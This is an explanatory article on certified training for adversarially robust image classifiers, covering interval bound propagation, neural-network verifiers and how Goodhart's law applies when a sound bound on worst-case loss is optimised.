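# Goodhart Effects in Training for Certified Robustness

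## How robustness is certified and how certificates become a training target

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network gives the same answer for every input within a set distance of a given one. Such proofs are needed because a change to a picture that no person would notice can make an image classifier's right answer wrong. They are usually impossible to obtain in practice for a network trained only for accuracy. Certified training, which dates in its present form from 2018, addresses this by adding a quantity that the proof depends on, a bound on how badly the network can perform, to the training objective. The bound then becomes subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a poor one once people optimise it. The proofs stay valid, but a network can score well on the bound while doing worse at what the bound was meant to ensure.

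### The perturbation ball and the specification

An image classification network takes a picture x, as a list of pixel values, and computes a score sᵢ (often called a logit) for each class i. Its answer is the class with the highest score, so only the differences between scores matter. If the true class is t, the network is right exactly when sₜ − sᵢ is positive for every other class i. Most experiments in this field use small standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes) and TinyImageNet (slightly larger photographs in 200 classes).

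An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to make the network err. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that defenders should begin by fixing precisely which alterations count, and only then ask whether a network withstands them. The usual choice is the perturbation ball, the set of all pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε:

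B(x) = { x′ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j }

When brightness is on a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 means that each pixel can change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps, independently of the others. This "ball" is a box with sides of length 2ε.

The specification is the formal statement that a certificate has to establish. Here it requires the difference sₜ − sᵢ to be positive for every x′ in B(x) and every wrong class i. It does not refer to how an image looks to a person. Mądry and colleagues chose the ball as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and left fuller notions of similarity to future research. The intended property, correct answers on every input that could plausibly arise, is much broader and harder to write down.

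### The worst-case loss

Training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to reduce a loss. For classifiers the standard loss is cross-entropy, which depends on the score differences alone:

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(sᵢ − sₜ)), with the sum running over the wrong classes i

It is close to zero when the true class leads by a wide margin, and it grows roughly in step with the gap when a wrong class leads. Ordinary training minimises the average of L over the training pictures. Training for robustness puts the worst point of each perturbation ball in place of the picture itself:

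minimise over θ: E [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(f(x′), t) ]

where E stands for the average over pictures and their labels. The quantity inside the brackets is the worst-case loss. If it falls below ln 2, about 0.69, then every wrong class scores below the true one everywhere in the ball, so the specification holds. A small enough worst-case loss is thus already a guarantee, provided that someone can compute it.

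The inner problem is hard to solve exactly for networks that alternate linear layers with ReLUs, units that leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear function, whose largest value is easy to find. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and every known exact method can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. They also found that many ReLUs drop out of the calculation in practice, so a single query on a modest network may be feasible. But training would require solving the inner problem again every time a picture is used, because the network's weights have changed since the last time.

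So nobody trains on the worst-case loss itself. Researchers replace it with something computable that lies either below it or above it.

### Bounding the loss from below: attacks

Any particular picture in the ball has a loss no greater than the maximum, so an attack algorithm that finds a bad picture supplies a lower bound. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the ball and repeats the step

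xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and Π then clips any pixel that is now outside the ball back to its edge. Adversarial training runs this attack on each training picture and updates the weights using the altered version.

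A failed PGD attack is evidence of robustness, and sometimes good evidence, but not proof. To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points per picture and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that attackers who use only gradients would not do much better, but conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows such a case. At ε = 0.1, 200 PGD steps with 10 restarts failed to change the network's answer on a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search of the same ball found a version that the network classifies as a two.

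### Bounding the loss from above: interval bound propagation

A relaxation gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss by replacing the set of outputs a layer can produce with a simpler set that contains every true output and some impossible ones. The bound is sound because the worst case over this larger set is at least as bad as the true worst case. The difference between this bound and the true worst-case loss is the slack.

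Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest relaxation in use. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, one layer at a time. Gowal and colleagues made it competitive as a training method in 2018, and Mirman and colleagues published a closely related approach the same year.

Each input pixel has a centre equal to its original value and a radius of ε. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns the centre c into Wc + b and the radius r into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute value of each entry of W. Absolute values are needed because each input can change in whichever direction moves the output further, so all the contributions to the radius add up. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the lower and upper limits (centre minus radius and centre plus radius) gives the new limits directly. Repeating these steps through the network gives a lower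 and an upper limit for every score.

Computing IBP bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per pass through the training data for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for IBP and 8.5 seconds for adversarial training. A method with a tighter relaxation took two minutes.

The cheapness has a price, which a network small enough to check by hand makes visible. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and let

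h₁ = x₁ + x₂,  h₂ = x₁ − x₂,  y = h₁ + h₂

IBP starts with centre 0 and radius 1 for both inputs. In the first layer, h₁ and h₂ each get a radius of 1 + 1 = 2, because the radius calculation uses the absolute values of the weights. Each therefore lies in [−2, 2], which is its exact range. The second layer adds the radii again and puts y in [−4, 4]. But x₂ cancels in the sum, so y = 2x₁ and its true range is [−2, 2]. For y to reach 4, h₁ and h₂ would both have to equal 2, which requires x₂ = 1 for h₁ and x₂ = −1 for h₂. IBP allows this impossible combination because it tracks only the two intervals, not the dependence of h₁ and h₂ on the same x₂.

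Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, generalize this point to networks made only of linear layers. The exact output radius comes from multiplying the weight matrices and then taking the absolute value of each entry in the product. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, so positive and negative terms can't cancel. In the example, the exact calculation gives 2 and IBP gives 4. Their measure of precision, propagation tightness, is the ratio of the exact width to the IBP width, here one half.

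IBP's bound in this example is still loose after adding ReLUs. If y = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂), the true range is [0, 2], but IBP gives [0, 4]. IBP would be exact if h₂ were x₁ + x₂, with no minus sign. The slack therefore depends on the weights, so training can change it.

### From a bound to a training loss

Suppose y in the ReLU example is the score of a wrong class, and the right class always scores 3. The wrong class's score never exceeds 2 on this ball, so the network is robust there. IBP can only show that the score is at most 4, so it can't certify this. The cross-entropy loss on the unperturbed input is ln(1 + e⁻³), about 0.05. An attack that stopped halfway, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, would find a loss of about 0.13. The true worst-case loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.31. The IBP loss is ln(1 + e), about 1.31, which is higher by 1 because the bound is loose.

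The general recipe is the same. Take the lower limit of the true class's score and the upper limits of all the others, and feed this most pessimistic set of scores to the ordinary cross-entropy formula. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, spells out why the result is a sound bound on the worst-case loss: cross-entropy rises whenever a wrong class's score rises, and it does not change if all the scores shift together. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, state the resulting order in one line:

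attack loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ IBP loss

Gowal and colleagues removed some of the slack in the bounds without extra computation. Since only score differences matter, they folded the subtraction sₜ − sᵢ into the last linear layer before bounding it, so that terms the two scores share in that layer cancel.

Every step in the IBP calculation has a usable gradient, so the usual training algorithm can minimize the bound like any other loss. Training on the bound from the very start is unstable, so Gowal and colleagues used a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the IBP loss. They started with all the weight on the ordinary loss and moved gradually to an even split, while ε grew from zero to its target. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the proven upper bound on the error rate fell from the previous best of 78.22% to 67.96%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it fell from 19.32% to 8.05%. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026)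 report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best current methods still rely on IBP, although the recent ones combine it with attacks. The resulting networks are much easier to verify than adversarially trained ones, but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

The IBP loss is the worst-case loss plus the slack, and gradient descent can lower it by reducing either one. A step that only tightens the intervals therefore lowers the loss, even though the network's true robustness is unchanged.

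### Checking the finished network

Once training is over there is time for a more careful proof. An incomplete verifier, such as IBP, computes a sound bound and stops. If the lower limit on every score difference is positive, the specification holds; otherwise the question stays open. A complete verifier settles it either way, given enough time. (Randomised smoothing, a separate route, gives certificates that hold with high probability and not with certainty.)

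Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that several earlier methods that had looked quite different were all built on it. The verifier first computes lower bounds on the score differences over the whole ball. If these are too loose to decide, it picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and splits the problem into one part for each sign. That ReLU is linear in each part, so the bounds tighten. A part is proved once its lower bounds are all positive. The verifier keeps splitting the others until it has proved every part or found a real counterexample. In the worst case it has to split every uncertain ReLU, and the running time is again exponential.

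The bounding step inside this loop normally uses tighter bounds than intervals give. CROWN, the method that *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds on, encloses each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines and carries linear expressions back to the inputs, so that terms can cancel on the way. On the small network above, the upper line for a ReLU with input z in [−2, 2] is z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, and so y ≤ 3. That improves on IBP's 4 but doesn't give a certificate when the right class scores exactly 3. Splitting both ReLUs does, because the four cases leave y equal to 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0, and none of these can exceed 2 in the region where it applies. *Beta-CROWN* contributed a fast method, able to run on graphics processors, for making this kind of bound account for the conditions that the splits introduce. Its verifier was up to a thousand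 times faster than earlier ones that solved a linear program for each part.

Its descendant, α,β-CROWN, came first among thirteen tools at the field's 2026 competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading entries all combine linear bounds computed on graphics processors with branch and bound. Even with up to 1,000 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions undecided on six networks that had been through certified training.

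A verifier can also be sound in theory but not in its implementation. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but networks run in rounded arithmetic, which can change the result in a borderline case. Verifiers can also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong or unsupported result against 3,164 solved instances for α,β-CROWN, 94 such results for another established tool, and 955 for an early prototype. The Goodhart problem is separate from these proof failures and would remain even if every verifier were flawless.

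### Three accuracies

Researchers summarise a network's performance with three percentages, measured on test images. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the network classifies every point in the perturbation ball correctly. Attack accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried.

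The goal is to measure true robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly throughout the ball. This is at least the certified accuracy, because each certified picture comes with a proof, and at most the attack accuracy, because each picture not counted in attack accuracy comes with a counterexample. The gap between these bounds varies enormously with the training method, as the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 2/255 in *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) show. MTL-IBP, in the last row, trains on a weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss.

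| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The two limits nearly meet for the IBP network, whose true robust accuracy is 56%, give or take 0.1 percentage points. The adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 72%. The zero reflects the verifier's limits more than the network's, because the verifier found no proof for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and the researchers then stopped testing.

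A low certified accuracy can therefore mean that a network is fragile or only that it is hard to analyse. For example, two networks in the 2026 competition, one a wider version of the other, were both trained with MTL-IBP for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The narrower network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images undecided, so its true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. The wider one is certified on only 60.28%, but 14.33% are undecided, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. The wider network may be more robust even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

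## What Goodhart's law means when the proxy is a proven bound

Certified accuracy is a proxy for true robust accuracy, so choosing networks by it can run into Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed in work on monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers start relying on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised the wording about measures that become targets. Most proxies can overestimate or underestimate the quantity they stand for, but a sound lower bound can only underestimate it, which limits how much damage optimisation can do.

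### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting high scores also selects favourable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The extremal variant appears when optimisation reaches conditions in which the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before. This can happen because the proxy was a simplification that worked only over the familiar range, or because the world behaves differently outside that range. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop predicting damage in the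 most destructive winds.

In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises the class average without teaching the students anything. The adversarial variant requires a second agent with its own aims, such as the breeders in a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India who raised cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

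### How much harm to expect

These descriptions don't settle when optimising a proxy is merely wasteful and when it does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the question with a very simple model:

M = G + ξ

G is the goal, M the measure and ξ the discrepancy between them. Only the fraction α with the highest M is kept from a large set of candidates, which could be settings of a network's weights. The calculated effect on G as α shrinks depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur.

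If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, the average G of the surviving candidates keeps rising as selection tightens, although the correlation between M and G among them falls extremely slowly towards zero. If G has a ceiling and ξ has an exponential tail, average G levels off and further selection is useless, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call weak Goodhart. If ξ has a power-law tail, huge discrepancies are much more common. Average G then rises at first but later drops sharply, eventually to the level of a candidate picked at random, because a very high M by then almost always comes from an extreme ξ. Along the way, the correlation among the survivors turns negative, which is called strong Goodhart.

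A high initial correlation between proxy and goal offers little protection against heavy tails. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, if the correlation over all candidates is 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14% can already be counterproductive. Keeping the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. Training a neural network is far more selective than keeping the top 1%.

The independence assumption doesn't suit certified training, where the discrepancy is a property of the network and changes with its weights. Even in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, the average goal can fall without limit once ξ may depend on G. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses two cases without this assumption. When goal and discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, G still grows without limit as M does. When ξ instead has a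 heavy tail and its largest values tend to occur where G is small, optimising M drives G to its minimum. A lighter tail makes this decline faster, contrary to what the independent case would suggest. How the discrepancy depends on the goal can therefore matter as much as the discrepancy's size.

### Why a sound bound limits the damage

For a network with weights θ, let R(θ) be the worst-case loss, averaged over the training pictures, and g(θ) the average slack. The bound that certified training minimises is

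U(θ) = R(θ) + g(θ), with g(θ) ≥ 0

Call the network with the least R "best" and the network with the least U "chosen". Then

R(chosen) ≤ U(chosen) ≤ U(best) = R(best) + g(best)

The first step holds because slack is never negative, and the second because no network has a lower U than the chosen one. Optimising the bound instead of the worst-case loss therefore leaves the worst-case loss at most g(best) above its minimum, where g(best) is the slack at the true optimum, however loose the bound is on other networks.

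The same argument, with the signs reversed, is standard in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm must choose how to act using only a fixed record of past decisions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates it with a choice among options whose average rewards are unknown. An option with only a few recorded trials may look excellent by luck, so picking the option with the highest estimate can go very badly. Picking the one with the highest lower confidence limit is safer, because the guarantee then depends only on how much the best option's reward is underestimated. Those limits hold with high probability, whereas a sound bound on a network's loss always holds.

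Three invented networks show what the limit allows and what it excludes.

| Network | Worst-case loss R | Slack g | Bound U | Loss found by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| C | 5.00 | 0.20 | 5.20 | 0.10 |

Minimising the bound selects B, although B's worst-case loss is 0.20 higher than A's. That difference is well within the limit of 0.60 set by A's slack. If these were losses on a single picture, B's bound would be low enough to certify the picture (below ln 2, about 0.69), but A's would not, even though A is robust on that picture too. Minimising the bound can never select C, because C's bound is at least 5.00 however tight the relaxation, and A's is 0.90.

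Minimising the attack loss leads straight to C. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the amount by which an attack underestimates the true worst-case loss the network's obscurity to that attack. Write it as o(θ), so that the attack loss is R(θ) − o(θ). The derivation above now gives

R(chosen) ≤ R(best) + o(chosen)

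The limit depends on the obscurity of the network that training produces, and training can lower the attack loss by increasing that obscurity. For C the obscurity is 4.90, and larger values are mathematically possible.

Real defences have failed in this way. Uesato and colleagues re-tested several defences that had been judged robust because they withstood earlier attacks. Their attack estimates the slope of the loss from small random changes to the image, so it doesn't need the network's gradients. One defence for ImageNet photographs fell from 75% accuracy to 0%, and one for CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to under 10%. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which started at 47%, did not collapse like this. An attack-based proxy can therefore work well in practice, but it puts no upper limit on the harm.

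In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's notation, the goal is −R, the measure is −U and the discrepancy is −g, which has no positive tail. A network that scores at least m on the measure also scores at least m on the goal. This rules out the case in which optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. Milder harm is still possible, because the measure improves between A and B while the goal worsens, which is a negative correlation.

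The guarantee can also be true but nearly useless. Nobody knows g(best), and for IBP it may be very large, since networks trained only to resist attacks tend to have very loose bounds. In that case a second limit applies, because the derivation works with any network in place of "best". A network that gives all ten CIFAR-10 classes the same score on every picture has zero slack and a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, which is the loss of a blind guess. The network with the lowest U therefore can't have a worst-case loss above 2.30.

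Actual training doesn't reach the minimum of U either. For whatever network it does produce,

R(trained) − R(best) = g(best) + [U(trained) − U(best)] − g(trained)

*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) splits the shortfall of a chosen policy in the same way. The term in brackets can be positive only if the optimiser has not found the minimum, in which case the shortfall can exceed g(best).

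### From the intended property to the reported number

The derivation covers one step in a longer chain:

intended property → specification → worst-case loss → bound → reported average

Each arrow replaces one thing with another that is easier to handle, and divergence can enter at any of them.

A perturbation ball can be a poor specification of the intended property. It leaves out most ordinary changes, such as rotating a picture. It can also include too much, and Uesato and colleagues note that ε has to be small enough for the correct label to stay the same throughout the ball. Soundness doesn't fix this mismatch, because a network can fully satisfy the specification and still fail on inputs outside the ball.

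The extremal variant is the closest of the four. Resistance to small pixel changes might go along with good behaviour on other inputs among ordinary networks, but might stop doing so among networks trained very hard for that resistance. The variant fits poorly in one respect, because the specification covers the wrong inputs before any training starts. That is a mistake in the target, and it becomes a Goodhart effect only if training on the ball makes the network worse on the neglected inputs than less training would have.

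Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that for general-purpose AI systems, nobody can predict the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, because nobody can write the true goal as a formula. The same difficulty applies to the intended property of an image classifier, but not to the worst-case loss, which has an exact definition and which researchers can bound from above and below after training.

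The worst-case loss can rank networks differently from the specification it stands in for, because the specification either holds or fails while the loss varies by degree. Suppose the logits of all nine wrong classes are 0.1 below that of the true class at the worst point of the ball. The specification holds, and the loss is 2.21. If instead one wrong class is 0.1 above the true class and the others are far below, the specification fails, but the loss is only 0.74.

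This matters little when the average loss is small. Every picture that violates the specification has a worst-case loss of at least ln 2, so if the average worst-case loss is 0.07, at most about 10% of pictures violate it. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives the corresponding bound for two-class problems that a classifier can solve perfectly.

The loss becomes an unreliable proxy for robust accuracy when even its lowest achievable value is high. Frank describes an extreme case, in which both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε, so nothing distinguishes them. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, and no classifier can do better. Another classifier assigns class one to positive scores and class two to negative ones, and its score is slightly positive everywhere except at the exact centre, where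 it is slightly negative. An attacker can move any input onto the centre or off it, so this classifier is wrong on every input under attack. But as its scores shrink towards zero, its average worst-case loss approaches ln 2, the lowest value possible, so training could nearly minimise the loss and still end with zero robust accuracy.

No convex loss, including cross-entropy, avoids this failure for every data distribution. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) adds that no useful guarantee of this general kind exists for the commonly used convex worst-case losses and most families of classifier used in practice. But Frank regards the failures as atypical. When the data distribution is continuous, the failures occur only if there are several optimal robust classifiers that differ non-trivially. The mismatch resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, since the loss and the specification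 agree under normal conditions and diverge under unusual ones, although here the unusual conditions come from the data rather than from optimisation.

**Worst-case loss to bound.** The bound U is the worst-case loss plus slack, g. Selecting for a low U also selects for a low g, much as regressional Goodhart selects for favorable noise. Unlike that noise, slack can't make a network look better than it is, because a network's worst-case loss is never higher than its bound. The problem is that selection passes over more robust networks when their slack is large.

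Causal Goodhart describes the mechanism better. Training can change the weights so that the intervals tighten while the worst-case loss stays the same, much as the teacher changes the grades. This comparison also fails in two ways. Changing the grades does not affect what the pupils know, but tightening the intervals restricts the weights, for instance the pattern of their signs, and this can raise the worst-case loss. Lower slack is also useful in itself, unlike a falsified grade, because it makes a network easier to certify.

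**Bound to reported average.** Researchers train a network on a finite set of images and report one average over a finite test set. Maier, Maier and David separate the excess loss of a trained model into three parts: the best model of the given type may be imperfect, the training data are a sample, and the optimiser stops short of the minimum. The part due to sampling is a regressional Goodhart effect in the ordinary sense, because a network can do well on its training images partly by luck. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law.

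Averaging causes a different problem, which none of the four variants describes well. An accurate average can still improve while some inputs get worse, because it gives no special weight to the inputs that are doing badly. This happens with average certified radius, which rewards large certified radii on easy images.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, so the earlier derivation also applies to choosing between finished networks. With the two networks from the 2026 competition, choosing the narrower one for its certified accuracy can lower true robust accuracy on the test images by at most 8.57 percentage points. This is the wider network's upper limit of 74.61% minus the narrower network's proven 66.04%.

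The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law does not fit naturally into this chain. An attacker who makes adversarial examples changes the inputs to a finished network and does not affect how the network got its score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained on a learned reward, uses the term only for a model that actively manipulates its proxy, and sets it aside because the models involved were too weak for such strategies. An image classifier has no strategy at all. A second agent could come in only from outside, if developers competing on certified accuracy chose whichever settings made their own method look better.

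### Telling a Goodhart effect from its look-alikes

Disappointing results after certified training do not necessarily indicate a Goodhart effect. At the link between worst-case loss and bound, the effect occurs when one network has a lower U but a higher R than another, as B does compared with A. Since R cannot feasibly be computed for large networks, a test has to use a lower limit on R from an attack and an upper limit from a verifier. If an attack on B finds a loss above the upper limit that a verifier proves for A, then B's worst-case loss must be higher than A's.

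The IBP and MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, described in the previous section, nearly complete such a test, with accuracies in place of losses. Attacks show that the IBP network's true robust accuracy is at most 56.10%. A verifier has proved that the MTL-IBP network's is at least 64.41%, so the MTL-IBP network is more robust on those images. The test still lacks each network's IBP loss. The IBP network's should be lower, since its training targeted that loss far more directly. If so, optimizing the bound harder produced a less robust network.

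Comparing a series of networks reveals more than comparing a pair. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes several numerical measures. The simplest is the drop in true reward from its peak to its value at full optimisation pressure. The true reward under training on the proxy can also be compared with the true reward under training on the real goal. For certified training, the pressure could be the weight on the IBP loss. A Goodhart effect would appear as true robust accuracy rising and then falling while the IBP loss keeps improving. The comparison with training on the real goal is possible only for networks small enough that the worst-case loss can be computed exactly.

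Two goals can conflict even if both are measured perfectly. If robustness requires a network to ignore details that help it classify ordinary pictures, clean accuracy will fall for reasons unrelated to any proxy. To test for this, one can look for another network, of similar size and trained on the same data, that does better on both goals. If one exists, at least some of the first network's loss was avoidable. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse et al., 2023) compared certified and adversarial training in this way. In most of its tasks, certified training did worse on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, by up to 25 and 15 percentage points respectively on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, with the usual separate limit on the change to each pixel, the best certified method was more robust than adversarial training.

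That is strong evidence against a simple trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but there may still be one between robustness and provability. A buyer who needs certificates may reasonably prefer B to A. The evidence on robustness is also inconclusive, because an attack gives only an upper limit on the adversarially trained networks' robustness. The MTL-IBP network is a cleaner comparison. It beats the IBP network on clean accuracy, on certified accuracy and under attack, so a trade-off among these three can't explain the IBP network's weakness.

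Sometimes training fails to find a network with a low bound. Computing the same bound, U, for both networks tests for this. If the less robust network has the higher U, the bound ranked them correctly and the optimiser fell short. This shortfall is the bracketed term in the decomposition above, with the more robust network in place of "best". Another check is to change only the optimiser. If robustness then improves along with the bound, the bound was not the obstacle.

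The check matters because one of the field's best-known puzzles may only look like a Goodhart effect. Training with tighter relaxations often gives lower certified robustness than training with loose intervals. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović and Balunović, 2021) attributes this to the discontinuity and sensitivity of the tighter relaxations, which make the loss hard to minimise by gradient descent. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) uses the same explanation and applies the second check by smoothing the loss while keeping the tight relaxation.

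If a verifier has a bug or ignores rounding error, its proof can be unsound, and the supposed bound can lie below the true worst-case loss. The slack is then negative and the derivation no longer holds. Under a Goodhart effect, by contrast, the attack loss is still at most the worst-case loss, which is still at most the bound. One can test for unsoundness by attacking the certified images while running the network in the same arithmetic as in actual use. A wrong answer inside a certified ball refutes that certificate. Checking each image is better than comparing overall percentages, because accuracy under attack can exceed certified accuracy even if a few certified images fail. An attack that finds no errors doesn't show that the verifier is sound.

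## How training tightens a bound by restricting the network

Interval bounds don't account for cancellation between positive and negative contributions. Training on the IBP loss reduces slack largely by reducing this cancellation, so the network loses the ability to compute functions that depend on it. Mao and colleagues worked out this mechanism for networks made only of linear layers and then measured it in ReLU networks. They first posted the work in 2023 and have since formalised all the proofs in Lean, so that a computer can check every step.

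### Cancellation and tightness

For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the smallest box around the true outputs and the IBP box have the same centre but different radii:

exact radius = |W₂W₁| ε

IBP radius = |W₂| |W₁| ε

Here ε is a column that lists the radius of each input. Propagation tightness, τ, is the exact radius of an output divided by its IBP radius. For the small network from the first section, with h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = h₁ + h₂, the matrices (rows separated by semicolons) are

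W₁ = (1, 1; 1, −1),  W₂ = (1, 1),  W₂W₁ = (2, 0),  |W₂||W₁| = (2, 2)

Both inputs have radius 1, which gives the tightness of 0.5 found earlier.

Each entry of W₂W₁ sums the contributions of all routes from one input to one output through the hidden neurons, where each route contributes the product of its two weights. The two routes from x₁ to y contribute 1 each, and the two from x₂ contribute 1 and −1, which cancel. If the outputs are score differences, the specification holds if and only if the exact box contains only positive values, so at τ = 1, IBP alone would always determine whether it holds.

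In the same network, training can reach τ = 1 while increasing the exact radius of y. Suppose y is the score of a wrong class, the right class always scores 3, and other parts of the network need h₁ to stay unchanged. Training can then change only the weight b in h₂ = x₁ − b·x₂, which starts at 1. For b between 0 and 1, the exact radius of y is 3 − b and the IBP radius is 3 + b.

| b | Exact radius | IBP radius | Tightness | Worst-case loss | IBP loss |
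|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The IBP loss keeps improving as b falls to zero, while the true worst-case loss more than doubles. The network starts out robust on this ball, but by the end the wrong class can tie with the right one. This is a Goodhart effect small enough to check by hand. It depends on h₁ also being used for something else, which prevents training from shrinking its weight on x₂. If training could shrink that weight too, both weights could go to zero together, and y would keep its exact radius of 2 with no slack left in the bound.

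### The sign condition

IBP is exact for every input box if and only if, for each pair of an input and an output, all nonzero contributions from the routes between them have the same sign. This is because the absolute value of a sum equals the sum of the absolute values only when no two terms have opposite signs. Networks with no negative weights always meet this condition, but they perform poorly. Networks with negative weights can also meet it if the contributions for each pair still have matching signs.

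The strictness of this condition is easiest to see when no weight is zero. The path from input j through hidden neuron k to output i has the sign of W₂[i,k] times the sign of W₁[k,j], and exactness requires this product to be the same for every k. The entry of W₂W₁ for output i and input j must therefore have the sign aᵢbⱼ, where aᵢ is the sign of W₂[i,k] and bⱼ is the sign of W₁[k,j] for any one fixed k. With d inputs and d outputs, there are 2d of these signs, and reversing all of them at once changes nothing, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in W₂W₁ are free. For d = 10, 19 of the 100 signs are free, and the signs in one row and one column determine the other 81.

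The outputs of such a network fall into two groups. Raising any one input moves all the outputs within a group in the same direction, and moves the two groups in opposite directions. No two outputs can move together when one input rises and in opposite directions when another does, so the network cannot compute even the pair x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. In an image classifier, one pixel could not count towards both "cat" and "dog" while another counted towards "cat" and against "dog". The classifier could still separate the two classes by the sizes of its weights, but it could not use the more obvious method of combining these two kinds of pixel.

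Zero weights can loosen this restriction. If each hidden neuron copies one input, only one route joins each input to each output, and every sign can again be chosen freely, but the first layer then does nothing except copy. Convolutional networks also have many zero weights, since each neuron sees only a small patch of the layer below. The count of 2d − 1 therefore doesn't apply to them directly, but the condition on routes does. This condition is harder to meet in deeper networks. In a fully connected network with four layers of width 100, a million routes join each input to each output, and all of them must have the same sign.

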